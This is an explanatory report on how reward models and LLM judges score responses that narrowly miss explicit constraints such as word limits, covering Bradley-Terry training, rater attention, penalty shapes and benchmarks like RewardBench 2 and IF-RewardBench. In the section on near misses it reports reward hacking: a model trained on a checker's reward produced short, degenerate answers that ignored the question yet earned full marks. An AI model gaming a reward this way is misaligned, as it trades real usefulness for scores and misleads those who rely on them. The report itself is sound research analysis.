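# How reward models and LLM judges score outputs that narrowly miss an explicit constraint

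## Graders, explicit constraints and near misses

Reward models and LLM judges are automated systems that score the output of large language models. Developers rely on them because a language model writes far more text than people could read and mark. They use the scores to train a model, to choose between several drafts of an answer, and to compare one model with another. Many requests include an explicit constraint, such as using at most 100 words, writing exactly five sentences, or avoiding a certain word. A response may miss such a constraint widely or narrowly. How graders score narrow misses matters because training moves a model towards responses that score well.

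Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" broadly, for any logic that scores performance, whether it is a program, a model or a human reviewer. This report uses the word more narrowly, for a learned system that scores responses, either a reward model or an LLM judge. A program that decides whether a requirement is met is a checker. Anthropic's comparison shows why developers use both. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. A model can handle free-form text, but its scores vary from run to run and have to be calibrated against human judgement.

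### What goes in and what comes out

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes how these models are usually trained. For each prompt, people or an automatic procedure compare two responses and label one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model then learns to give the chosen response the higher score, using a formula that converts the gap between the two scores into a probability of preference. The model gives no reasons for its scores, so if a 100-word answer scores 3.5 and a 101-word answer scores 3.2, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the difference came from the extra word, a duller opening or a factual error.

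An LLM judge is a general language model with a grading prompt, and its output depends on that prompt. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a developer feature that the company is withdrawing, describes how one works. The developer writes instructions, inserts the response and perhaps a reference answer, and sets a score range such as 0 to 1. The judge returns its reasoning steps and a number. The system clips numbers outside the range and converts anything non-numeric to 0. In one of the guide's sample prompts, an exact match with the reference scores 1, a similar meaning scores 0.5 and anything else scores 0.

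Other prompts ask the judge to choose between responses or to give a list of verdicts. Malik and colleagues had judges either pick the best of four responses or rate each one alone, and reported whichever setting suited each judge better. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, a benchmark of writing tasks with 39 requirements each, had a judge give constraint-level verdicts by answering yes or no to every requirement in turn.

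### Where the scores go

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 candidate answers. Only the ranking matters, so if the limit is 100 words and a 101-word response scores highest, the user gets that response even if one within the limit scored only slightly lower.

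In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from comparisons between responses, often made by humans. The model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores higher. In training, the size of the gap between scores can matter as well as their order, because methods such as GRPO compare each response's score with the scores of others in its group.

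Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with checkers. A program counts the words or searches for the banned term and sets the reward by the result, without judging the quality of the writing. *LIFT* (2026) describes a checker that gives a reward of 1.0 when a response meets every requirement in the prompt and 1/256 when it misses any.

When requirements need judgement as well as counting, developers write a rubric, a list of separate criteria for grading a response. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a common approach in which rules check hard requirements such as length, and an LLM judge assesses soft ones such as tone. The results form a single reward that is either all-or-nothing or proportional to the share of criteria met.

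When developers evaluate a finished model, they publish the judge's verdicts as the result. Sharma and colleagues report the share of yes answers as a model's satisfaction rate. A judge that passes outputs with small violations will inflate such a rate, and no later step corrects the error.

### Explicit constraints and near misses

An explicit constraint is a stated requirement on the output that can in principle be determined to be met or not. This includes "at most 100 words" but not "write engagingly". *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to follow precise instructions, breaks every such constraint into a scope (which part of the response it governs), a target (what to measure there) and a range (the values it allows). For a 100-word limit, the scope is the whole response, the target is the word count, and the range is anything up to 100. For a banned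 word, the target is the number of uses and the only allowed value is zero.

The words "in principle" matter in that definition because programs can count differently. One program counts a hyphenated compound as one word and another counts it as two, so the same text can have 100 words or 101. When an output is a near miss, such conventions decide whether it meets the constraint. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a study of how models revise their own drafts, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed the rules for counting words, splitting sentences and matching terms before they measured anything.

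A near miss is a response that breaks an explicit constraint by a small amount and is otherwise acceptable. The second condition matters because a response can meet a constraint and still answer badly. Under a 100-word limit, for example, a good answer of 101 words may be preferable to an empty text of 90. *LIFT* reports that when Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on the checker's reward alone, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18, and the checker kept giving full marks to short, degenerate texts that ignored the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found a similar problem across five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on such constraints raised average constraint satisfaction from 27 to 45 out of 100 but lowered response quality from 4.5 to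 3.0 out of 10.

How often near misses occur depends heavily on the model. Jiang and colleagues asked 19 models for texts of an exact length that also kept certain words or phrases, and told each model after every draft how far off it was. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.6 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 percent and Qwen3 32B in 30 percent. The strongest models can hit a word count when a program measures it for them, but many smaller ones, including the kind researchers commonly train, cannot.

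### Three distances that look alike

"Close to compliant" can refer to three different quantities, and a grader may track one of them while its users suppose it tracks another.

Violation size is how far a response is from satisfying one constraint, measured in that constraint's own unit. Against a limit of 100 words, a response of *n* words has a violation size of max(0, *n* − 100), so responses of 100, 101, 120 and 200 words have sizes of 0, 1, 20 and 100 words. A response can miss an exact target by being too short or too long, so Jiang and colleagues use a signed error, the word count minus the target, and record separately whether the draft passed. To compare violations in different units, such as words and paragraphs, Wen and colleagues divide each distance by a scale suited to its constraint.

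The number of constraints a response misses doesn't show how far it missed each one. Suppose a request has five constraints, including a 100-word limit and a requirement to use five sentences. Responses of 101 and 200 words that satisfy the other four constraints both meet 80 percent of them. A third response with 101 words and six sentences meets only 60 percent, so it ranks below the 200-word response even though it misses both constraints narrowly. Under all-or-nothing scoring, all three get zero. The two ways of counting can give very different scores for the same model. On the test set of Wen and colleagues, where an instruction has about five constraints on average, Seed-2.0-Pro satisfied 69.5 percent of the individual constraints but satisfied every constraint in only 21.8 percent of the instructions.

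The third quantity is closeness in meaning, which causes trouble with forbidden terms. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using a few listed words. The prompt banned the listed words and any word with the same root, but allowed synonyms. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91.2 percent of the Italian cards. The larger gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning on, reached 97.4 percent, and all its remaining violations were words that shared a root with a listed word.

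If an instruction bans the word "teach", an output that uses "teach" violates it. "Teacher" also violates it if the ban extends to the root. "Instruct" does not, even though its meaning is close, so a grader that lowers the score for "instruct" is applying a rule the instruction doesn't contain. When the instruction bans an idea instead of a word, a paraphrase does violate it. If a company tells a model to keep layoffs out of a press release, "workforce reduction" breaks the instruction, but a search for the word "layoffs" will miss it.

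### What one extra word should cost

The penalty for exceeding a word limit can range from 0 (no loss) to 1 (loss of the whole score for this constraint). A step function applies the full penalty as soon as a response exceeds the limit. A linear function might add 0.01 for each extra word. A tolerance band applies no penalty for an excess of up to, say, 10 percent, and the full penalty beyond that.

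| Words in response | Violation size | Step function | Linear function | Tolerance band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Working graders can use both step functions and tolerance bands. In the judge prompt of Sharma and colleagues, a response satisfies "less than N words" only if its count is below N, and "about N words" if its count is within 10 percent of N. When N is 100, a response of exactly 100 words fails the strict constraint. Under the loose one, 101 words passes, while 80 and 120 fail. The tolerance band still has a sharp upper cutoff, since 110 words passes and 111 fails.

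Wen and colleagues instead use a curve, with a graded reward of exp(−3*v*), where *v* is the violation size divided by its scale. If the scale is the limit itself, 100 words, the penalties for 101, 120 and 200 words are about 0.03, 0.45 and 0.95. The curve is steeper than the straight line at first and flattens later.

None of these shapes is right in general, because the harm depends on what the limit is for. If a web form cuts off text after 100 words, a 101-word statement that ends "the defendant was never charged" reaches its reader as "the defendant was never". The extra word does real damage, and a penalty of 0.01 would be far too small. If the form instead rejects any entry over the limit, 101 words and 200 words are equally useless, and the step function describes the harm exactly. Someone who asks for about 100 words because that is roughly what fits in an email loses nothing at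 101 and not much at 120. For a reader short of time, each extra word adds about the same amount of harm, which is the linear case.

Software that reads a model's output often rejects near misses. Wen and colleagues point out that when a program expects a fixed format, even minor deviations can stop it from parsing the text. OpenAI's guide gives an example of a contact record whose two fields are graded differently. The name earns credit by similarity because a misspelt name still identifies the person, while the email address earns 1 or 0 because a misspelt address reaches nobody. The grade is the average of the two, so a record with a wrong address cannot score above 0.5.

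The same guide advises developers to produce "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that shifts gradually indicates which changes help during training. That is a good reason, but it has no bearing on how harmful a near miss is. A smooth reward may be the best way to teach a model to get under a limit even when outputs over the limit have no value.

A grader usually has to apply a limit such as "no more than 100 words" without being told its purpose. One can argue for leniency, since people use round numbers loosely and a harsh penalty may reject the best answer in favour of a duller one that fits. The case for strictness seems stronger when the prompt gives a firm figure without "about" or "roughly". The user set the limit and doesn't have to justify it, a grader that guesses at the purpose can guess wrong, and trimming one word usually does the response little harm. Under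 Anthropic's guide, the task writer should make everything the grader checks clear from the description, and two experts should independently reach the same verdict. A bare word limit often fails that standard when the grader has to decide how heavily to penalise a miss.

### Detection, order and size

A proportionate penalty lowers the score when a constraint is violated, grows with the violation and matches the harm done. This gives three tests for a grader, each stricter than the last. It passes the *detection* test if it scores the 101-word response below an equally good one of 100 words. It passes the *order* test if the score keeps falling as the length rises from 101 to 120 to 200 words, and the *size* test if each drop matches the harm done.

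The step function passes on detection but fails on order, because it gives 101 and 200 words the same penalty. The linear function passes on both but fails on size for the form that cuts off a crucial word. The tolerance band fails on detection when the limit is firm, because it does not penalize the 101st word. If the harm is already complete at 101 words, as with the rejecting form, a flat penalty is correct, and order requires only that 200 words never score higher than 101.

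The hard part of running these tests on a real grader is finding equally good responses. Two responses that differ in length usually differ in many other ways, and a reward model's single score combines all those differences. One remedy is to change a compliant response as little as possible until it breaks the constraint. *Rubrics to Tokens* uses a language model to make such minimal rewrites as training examples, and the same method can produce matched pairs for a test.

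Benchmarks mostly test only whether graders can detect a violation. In the precise-instruction part of *RewardBench 2*, a grader sees one response that satisfies a constraint and three that do not, and earns a point if it ranks the compliant one first. Checkers supply the labels, and Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that compliance had not spoiled the answer. Random choice would score 25 percent. The highest score among the leading models in mid-2025 was 66.3 percent, from a Skywork reward model, while Claude Opus 4 as a judge scored 41.9 percent. Those graders are now old, and the figures do not separate near misses from large ones.

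Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, comes closer to measuring severity. The study had models refine research proposals over several turns under fixed constraints, then had people and an LLM judge label each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated. Of the 486 constraints that both labelled, people marked 27 as violated and 34 as stretched, while the judge marked none as violated and 26 as stretched. Constraints on a research plan leave more room for interpretation than a word count does, and human labels can be wrong, but this judge still missed many faults that people saw. Scores also varied by judge. On the same proposals, GPT-5.4 gave adherence scores about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 4.

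## How a broken constraint enters a reward model's score

Any penalty a reward model applies for a narrowly missed constraint, such as 101 words under a 100-word limit, comes from its training data rather than a hand-written rule. These data usually consist of comparisons in which one response was preferred to another. The size of the penalty depends on how often the compliant response was preferred and on how the training formula turns those preferences into scores.

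### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response a score *r* and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that response A beats response B:

P(A beats B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If a 100-word answer scores 3.5 and a 101-word answer scores 3.2, the difference is 0.3, and the formula predicts that the shorter answer wins 57 percent of the time.

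During training, developers adjust the model's weights to make a loss as small as possible. For one comparison, Malik and colleagues write the loss as:

loss = log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen)))

The pairwise loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.55 when the chosen response scores 0.3 higher, and 0.05 when it scores 3 higher. Training on each labelled pair pushes the two scores apart, strongly while the model ranks them wrongly and weakly once the chosen response is well ahead.

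The label affects this formula only by deciding which response counts as chosen. Suppose the limit is 100 words, and one rater rejects a 101-word response for being too long while another rejects a 200-word response for the same reason. In each case, the label records that the other response won, but not by how much.

The formula also has no zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot establish which score means "acceptable". In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that needed numerical targets as well as rankings. Their 273,000 preference pairs contained no such numbers, so they invented targets for the two responses in each pair, on either side of zero and exactly 1 apart, regardless of how much better the preferred response was.

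### What raters notice

A single preference label doesn't record how much better the preferred response is, so the size of a learned score gap has to come from how consistently many labels agree. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one exceeds a word limit. In a share *q* of comparisons, the rater notices the overrun and picks the compliant response. In the rest, the rater picks at random. The compliant response then wins (1 + *q*)/2 of the time. Average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this win rate, which happens at a score gap of ln((1 + *q*)/(1 − *q*)).

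| Overrun | Rater notices | Compliant response wins | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 10% | 55% | ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 |
| Moderate | 50% | 75% | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Gross | 90% | 95% | ln 19 ≈ 2.94 |
| Any size | 100% | 100% | no finite value |

The penalty for 200 words is almost fifteen times the penalty for 101, so this reward model would rank responses of 100, 101 and 200 words in the right order. But the penalty depends on how visible the violation is, regardless of the harm it does. If a web form cuts off the 101st word and this reverses the meaning of a sentence, the extra word does serious damage, but the penalty is still 0.20. If a user asks for an emoji after every sentence and the response has none, most raters will notice immediately, and the penalty could approach 2.94 even though the omission does little harm.

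Other preferences can also easily outweigh a gap of 0.20. Suppose raters choose answers with bullet points over equally good plain ones 60 percent of the time. This modest preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the two effects add up, a bulleted answer of 101 words scores about 0.20 higher than a plain answer of 100, and best-of-N sampling would return the bulleted answer, which breaks the limit. The same preference would hardly matter if the bulleted answer were far over the limit.

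More attentive raters would not fully solve the problem. If raters noticed every overrun, they would always prefer the compliant response, whether the other response had 101 words or 200. The loss would keep falling as both score gaps widened, and their final sizes would depend on when training stopped and what the model had learned from other examples. Detection would improve, but these pairs would no longer show which violation was worse. Developers could recover the order by having raters compare the 101-word response directly with the 200-word one.

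There is a better case for preference data. A rater who notices that a 101-word answer is one word over the limit may still choose it because its content is better. Over many such choices, the win rate measures how much quality people will give up for compliance, which is closer to a measure of harm. This only works if raters notice the violation and know what the limit is for. A rater who forgave the extra word and one who never counted produce the same preference label, so a reward model trained on those labels can't distinguish the two cases.

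Wang and colleagues cite a more general result from Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). When raters' preferences depend on something the model cannot observe, Bradley-Terry training in effect ranks responses by Borda count, which reflects how often each response beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ from one based on the responses' average value to people. Suppose nine raters in ten slightly prefer a fuller answer of 101 words, while the tenth needs text for a form that rejects anything over 100 words. The longer answer wins 90 percent of comparisons, so its score is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, although it is worthless to one person in ten.

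It is hard to say how often human raters notice small violations, but there are reasons to expect that they seldom do. Wang and colleagues put agreement between annotators at about 63 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Careful checking also takes effort. In Kruthof's study of research proposals, the guidelines required people to read each proposal in full because violations are "sometimes subtle", and allowed about two hours for 55 items. People choosing the better of two chat answers have much less reason to check details such as word counts.

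The rater is often a language model. One of the two preference sets that Malik and colleagues used to train their own reward models contains about 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. If the labelling model misses a broken constraint, the reward model learns to miss it too. In Kruthof's study, the LLM judge marked as satisfied 21 constraints that people had marked as violated.

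### One compliant response among four

Malik and colleagues built Precise IF, the subset of *RewardBench 2* that tests precise instruction following, by adding a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to each of 160 prompts from real users. Only one of the four responses to each prompt meets the constraint, so guessing would score 25 percent.

Malik and colleagues took all four responses from the same model because responses from one model tend to be of similar quality, and it is unclear whether a poor answer that meets the constraint should beat a good one that misses it. They also dropped the harshest word-level constraints, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them spoiled the answers. Using one model also avoids a bias they found in a separate experiment on 977 prompts, where reward models slightly favoured text from the language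 model they were built on.

| Grader | Precise IF | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9% | 86.2% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2% | 95.4% |

In Focus, another subset of the benchmark, the three wrong responses drift off topic or answer a different question. The Skywork reward model makes almost no mistakes there but fails on a third of the precise instructions, which include constraints such as avoiding the letter "u". The gap is even wider for QRM-Gemma-2-27B, another reward model.

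These percentages come from choices among four responses, so they need to be converted before comparison with two-way tests, where guessing scores 50 percent. If the Bradley-Terry formula is extended to four responses, a grader with a gap of *g* picks the compliant one with probability exp(*g*)/(exp(*g*) + 3). On that assumption, Claude Opus 4's 41.9 percent corresponds to winning about 68 percent of two-way comparisons, and Skywork's 66.3 percent to about 86 percent. The illustrative gap of 0.20 would give only 29 percent in the four-way test, where guessing scores 25 percent.

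Larger reward models did no better. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models and data sets, and the best from each combination scored between 31.9 and 45.0 percent on Precise IF. With the same training data, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B scored 41.9 percent and one built on the 8B version scored 44.4 percent. With 160 prompts, sampling error is about 8 points either way, so this doesn't show that the smaller model is better, but it does suggest that increasing model size alone didn't solve the problem.

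These results may arise because the training labels didn't teach the models to penalize such violations, or because the models can't detect them. A standard reward model produces its score without generating text, so it can't write out a count. LLM judges can reason in writing, but they also have trouble with fine distinctions. When Malik and colleagues asked judges to rate each response from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several of the four responses the same rating. A judge that gives an 8 to both the 100-word and the 101-word response has not penalized the violation.

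Newer results favour the first explanation, at least for one judge. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 of the Precise IF prompts, where it scored 45.0 percent. They used the other 100 to develop a written guide on how to compare responses and which criteria to put first. With the guide in its prompt, the same model scored 76.1 percent. The gain is too large to attribute to chance, even with a sampling error of about 11 points, though the guide was developed on prompts of the same kind. Much of the judge's failure seems to have come from how it compared responses and which criteria it put first. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, rose only from 30.0 to 42.8 percent, so inability probably explains more of its failure.

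Scores for dedicated reward models have changed less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 67.8 percent on Precise IF and 99.2 percent on Focus for a variant of the leading model. These graders do not include the strongest general models of late 2026, which may well do better.

Precise IF also doesn't separate narrow misses from wide ones. One of its prompts asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence, and one of the rejected answers has emojis only after its last sentence. An answer with no emojis, or one missing an emoji after only one of ten sentences, would get the same label.

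### Missing one constraint or several

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark for graders that varies how badly a response fails by the number of constraints it breaks. A different benchmark, also called IFBench, by Pyatkin and colleagues, tests the models that write responses and supplied the constraint types for Precise IF.

Each of its 444 instructions contains three to five constraints, worked into ordinary prose. GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each instruction. Peng and colleagues paired a response that met every constraint with one that missed some, and grouped the pairs by how many constraints were missed. The table gives the share of pairs in which each grader preferred the compliant response, where guessing would score 50 percent.

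| Grader | Three or more missed (47 pairs) | Two missed (133 pairs) | One missed (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 74.4% | 64.0% |

ArmoRM and the Skywork model are reward models, while GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are general language models acting as judges. On the 264 pairs where a response missed only one constraint, GPT-4o's accuracy was slightly above 50 percent, within sampling error of chance. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better but still chose wrongly in more than a third of these pairs. ArmoRM learned from ratings on 19 attributes, including instruction following, so its training data did include the size of differences in quality. But ratings, like preferences, can reflect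 a violation only if the rater noticed it, and ArmoRM did no better than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which scored 59.8 percent on the same pairs.

GPT-4o's figures also suggest what a reward model would learn from labels like those in the 270,000-pair set. If GPT-4o prefers the compliant response 54.4 percent of the time when one constraint is broken, the learned score gap is ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, which is close to the invented 0.20. The gap is about 0.67 for two broken constraints and about 1.74 for three or more. These estimates are rough because they pool different prompts and the paired responses differ in other ways too.

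The falling accuracy could arise from detection alone, even if graders don't penalise worse responses more. Suppose a grader detects each violation independently with the same probability, picks the compliant response if it detects any, and otherwise picks at random. ArmoRM's 59.5 percent accuracy for one missed constraint then implies that it detects 19 percent of violations. The same rate predicts 67 percent accuracy for two missed constraints and 73 percent for three, almost exactly its actual results. For o3-mini the predictions are 75 and 82 percent, also close to its results. Neither result requires a grader that weighs one violation more heavily than another. Accuracy rises faster than predicted for GPT-4o and the Skywork model, which reach 85.1 and 87.2 percent for three missed constraints, compared with predictions of 62 and 66 percent. They may combine the violations in some way,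 or the responses that missed three constraints may have been worse in other respects.

A response that misses only one constraint can still miss it by a wide margin. A 300-word response under a 100-word limit belongs in the one-missed group if it satisfies everything else. Peng IFBench also includes style and content constraints, such as tone or level of detail, for which there may be no clear measure of distance. The one-missed column therefore doesn't measure how well graders handle near misses. They would probably do worse on a subset of narrow misses, but the benchmark provides no way to confirm that.

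Peng and colleagues built it partly to evaluate RewardAgent, which adds code checks to a reward model's score. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which has graders rank several responses to the same instruction, also found significant deficiencies in current judge models.

### Surface cues and small edits

When a violation makes only a small difference to the score, other features of the text, such as length, can decide the ranking. Peng and colleagues note that reward models often favour longer, more detailed answers. Under an upper word limit, the words that break the limit may therefore also raise the score.

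In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such features affect a reward model. They neutralised the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of the preferred response in each training pair, keeping its content and leaving the rejected response unchanged. They then recorded how much the score gap changed and whether the ranking flipped. Several kinds of edit changed the gap substantially and flipped some rankings. During training, they reduced the weight of pairs that were sensitive to these edits, down to a tenth of the normal weight.

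The RM-Bench benchmark varies the style and length of responses, and in its hard part, presentation is a poor guide to quality. There, a reward model built on Qwen3-4B with ordinary Bradley-Terry training chose correctly in 41.3 percent of pairs, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The new weighting raised that to 50.0 percent. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy from 49.8 to 54.4 percent.

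This remedy carries a risk for explicit constraints. Wordiness and formatting are distractions when the prompt leaves them open, but they are part of the task when it sets a word limit or asks for bullet points, and a large change in score may then be right. Teaching a reward model to disregard length in general could weaken its response to a length limit, unless the edits take account of what the prompt asked for.

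Editing a response and scoring it again is also the most direct way to find out what a score depends on. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name specific behaviours that might explain why one response outscored another. To test each explanation, they added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed only if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it. For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3, 48.4 percent of the best explainer's proposals passed, against 35.6 percent of GPT-4o's. Since most of these plausible explanations failed, it is unsafe to assume that a 101-word response scores below a 100-word one because of the extra word.

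Deleting one word from a 101-word response to meet a 100-word limit changes its wording as well as its compliance, so the score might move because of the wording alone. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that finds the words to which a score is most sensitive and has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, repeating until the reward model's preference reverses. Because the search is designed to find such reversals, it shows that they exist but not that they are common. A fair test of the constraint's effect would delete different words in turn, add harmless words to compliant responses as a control, and average the results.

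*FormalRewardBench* (2026) gives indirect evidence that graders miss small faults more often, even when the faults are just as serious. It tests whether graders can recognise flawed proofs in formal mathematics, where any error makes a proof invalid. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 52 percent of items with minimal variations and 70 percent of those with forced mistakes. GPT-5.2 was right on 40 and 52 percent, respectively. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Selene-1-70B, a model built for judging, did better on the minimal variations. Checking a proof is also very different from checking a word limit, but the Claude and GPT results fit the rater illustration's assumption that people find less conspicuous faults harder to catch.

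A proper test of near misses would vary the size of one violation while holding the rest of the response steady, and would measure score gaps as well as rankings. *RewardBench 2* already measures gaps in its Ties subset, which contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the subset's score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The equivalent for a 100-word limit would require the score drop from 100 to 101 words to exceed the spread among equally good responses that comply. Wen and colleagues set their graded penalty by formula, so their work doesn't show whether a reward model would learn one from comparisons.

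## How LLM judges check constraints one by one

Because a reward model gives a single score, good writing can mask a missed word limit. An LLM judge can instead give a separate verdict on each constraint, so anyone can see which one the response failed, provided the verdicts are right.

### From checklist to score

A person or a language model first splits the instruction into a checklist of requirements. The judge reads the response and gives a verdict on each item, and a program averages the verdicts. In *IF-RewardBench*, a verdict *j* is 1 if the response satisfies a constraint and 0 if it does not, so a response to an instruction with *n* constraints scores:

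score = (*j*₁ + *j*₂ + … + *j*ₙ) / *n*

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The checklist covers whether there are exactly two sentences, whether the text avoids "e", and whether the grammar is correct. The right answers are yes, no and yes, which average to 2/3.

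Mistakes in the checklist carry through to the score. If the checklist leaves out a word limit, no verdict will show that a response is too long. For *IF-RewardBench*, annotators corrected machine-written checklists that omitted constraints, invented new ones, kept ones that a later message had replaced, or changed the meaning of the original. They also had to keep each item atomic, so that it covered a single requirement. If one item combined several requirements, such as "five bullet points of at most ten words each", a response with five bullets, one of them eleven words long, would get the same zero as a response with no bullets.

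The prompt also affects how a judge treats near misses. Lee and colleagues tell the judge to consider each constraint independently and not to reward fluency when the response breaks one. The prompt in *IF-RewardBench* tells the judge to be strict but to accept any length within 10 percent of the target, so a 109-word answer passes even when the instruction just says "100 words". This tolerance doesn't apply when the instruction gives a range of lengths.

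When an LLM judge makes an overall judgement, by choosing between responses or giving a single rating, it has no checklist. It has to find the constraints, check them and weigh them against each other in one step.

### Does the checklist help?

*IF-RewardBench* tests both methods on 842 instructions. Some come from longer conversations, and others include a system prompt, which is standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user writes. Sixteen models wrote 6,011 responses, and all the responses to each instruction came from the same model. Scripts, where available, labelled each constraint as followed or not followed, and people labelled the rest. One response ranks above another only if it satisfies every constraint the other satisfies and at least one more. With this rule, nobody has to decide whether a missing title is worse than an overlong text.

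The benchmark measures verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall. For violated constraints, precision is the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A judge that finds six of ten violations and raises two false alarms has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67.

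The benchmark scores rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 when the judge orders every pair of responses correctly, 0 when it gets as many pairs wrong as right, and −1 when it reverses every pair. The table averages results over the three types of instruction.

| Grader | F1, satisfied constraints | F1, violated constraints | Ranking with checklist | Ranking by overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
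| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | – | 0.133 |

All the judges recognise satisfied constraints well and differ mainly in how well they find violations. Gemini 3 Pro comes fairly close to the human score on violations, while Llama 3.3 70B scores less than half the human score. If there were no ties, Gemini 3 Pro's rank correlation of 0.609 would mean it ordered about 80 percent of pairs correctly, against 88 percent for people. The eight dedicated reward models all averaged below 0.2, and the Skywork model did best among them. These models could only give overall judgements, so their scores should be compared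 with the last column.

The checklist appears to help every general model in the table, but the overall judges also didn't have the human-corrected list of constraints. This matters most when the system prompt and the user's request conflict. In one case, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points and the user asks for five. The system prompt takes priority in the answer key, and the checklist specifies three. Without the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both preferred the response that followed the user's request. On a group of instructions where such conflicts are frequent, GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.568, much worse than guessing.

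On single-turn instructions, where a system prompt cannot cause such conflicts, the checklist's advantage disappears for the stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.561 with the checklist and 0.589 without it, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.359 and 0.397, and GPT-5-mini scored about the same either way. Weaker models still scored higher with the checklist. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 0.202 with it and 0.098 without it.

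Overall judgement also did well when judges picked the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. For eight of the twelve general models in this test, it selected responses that met slightly more constraints than those chosen with the checklist. GPT-5-mini's choices met 85.7 percent of constraints with overall judgement and 83.8 percent with the checklist. Ties may partly explain the difference. If a judge answers yes to every checklist question for three responses, all three tie for the top score, whereas in a direct comparison the judge has to pick one.

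A checklist helps most when a judge would otherwise overlook constraints or misread which ones apply, and less when a strong judge can already find the constraints in a simple request.

### The pairs that the annotators removed

*IF-RewardBench* used annotators to review every pair of responses and remove the ambiguous ones, including those in which both responses broke a constraint but the lower-ranked response broke it less severely. About 71 percent of the pairs remained.

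Suppose an instruction sets a 100-word limit and asks for a title. One response has 180 words and a title, while another has 101 words and no title. Both exceed the limit and only the longer one has a title, so the ranking rule puts it first. But it is 80 words over the limit, while the other is one word over, so a reasonable reader could prefer the shorter response. The annotators removed pairs like this.

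If both responses had a title, they would have the same labels: "followed" for the title and "not followed" for the word limit. Neither could rank above the other, so the pair would not have entered the benchmark. The benchmark therefore has no pair in which the size of a violation alone decides the right answer, and a judge that treats 101 words exactly like 180 could still reach a perfect correlation.

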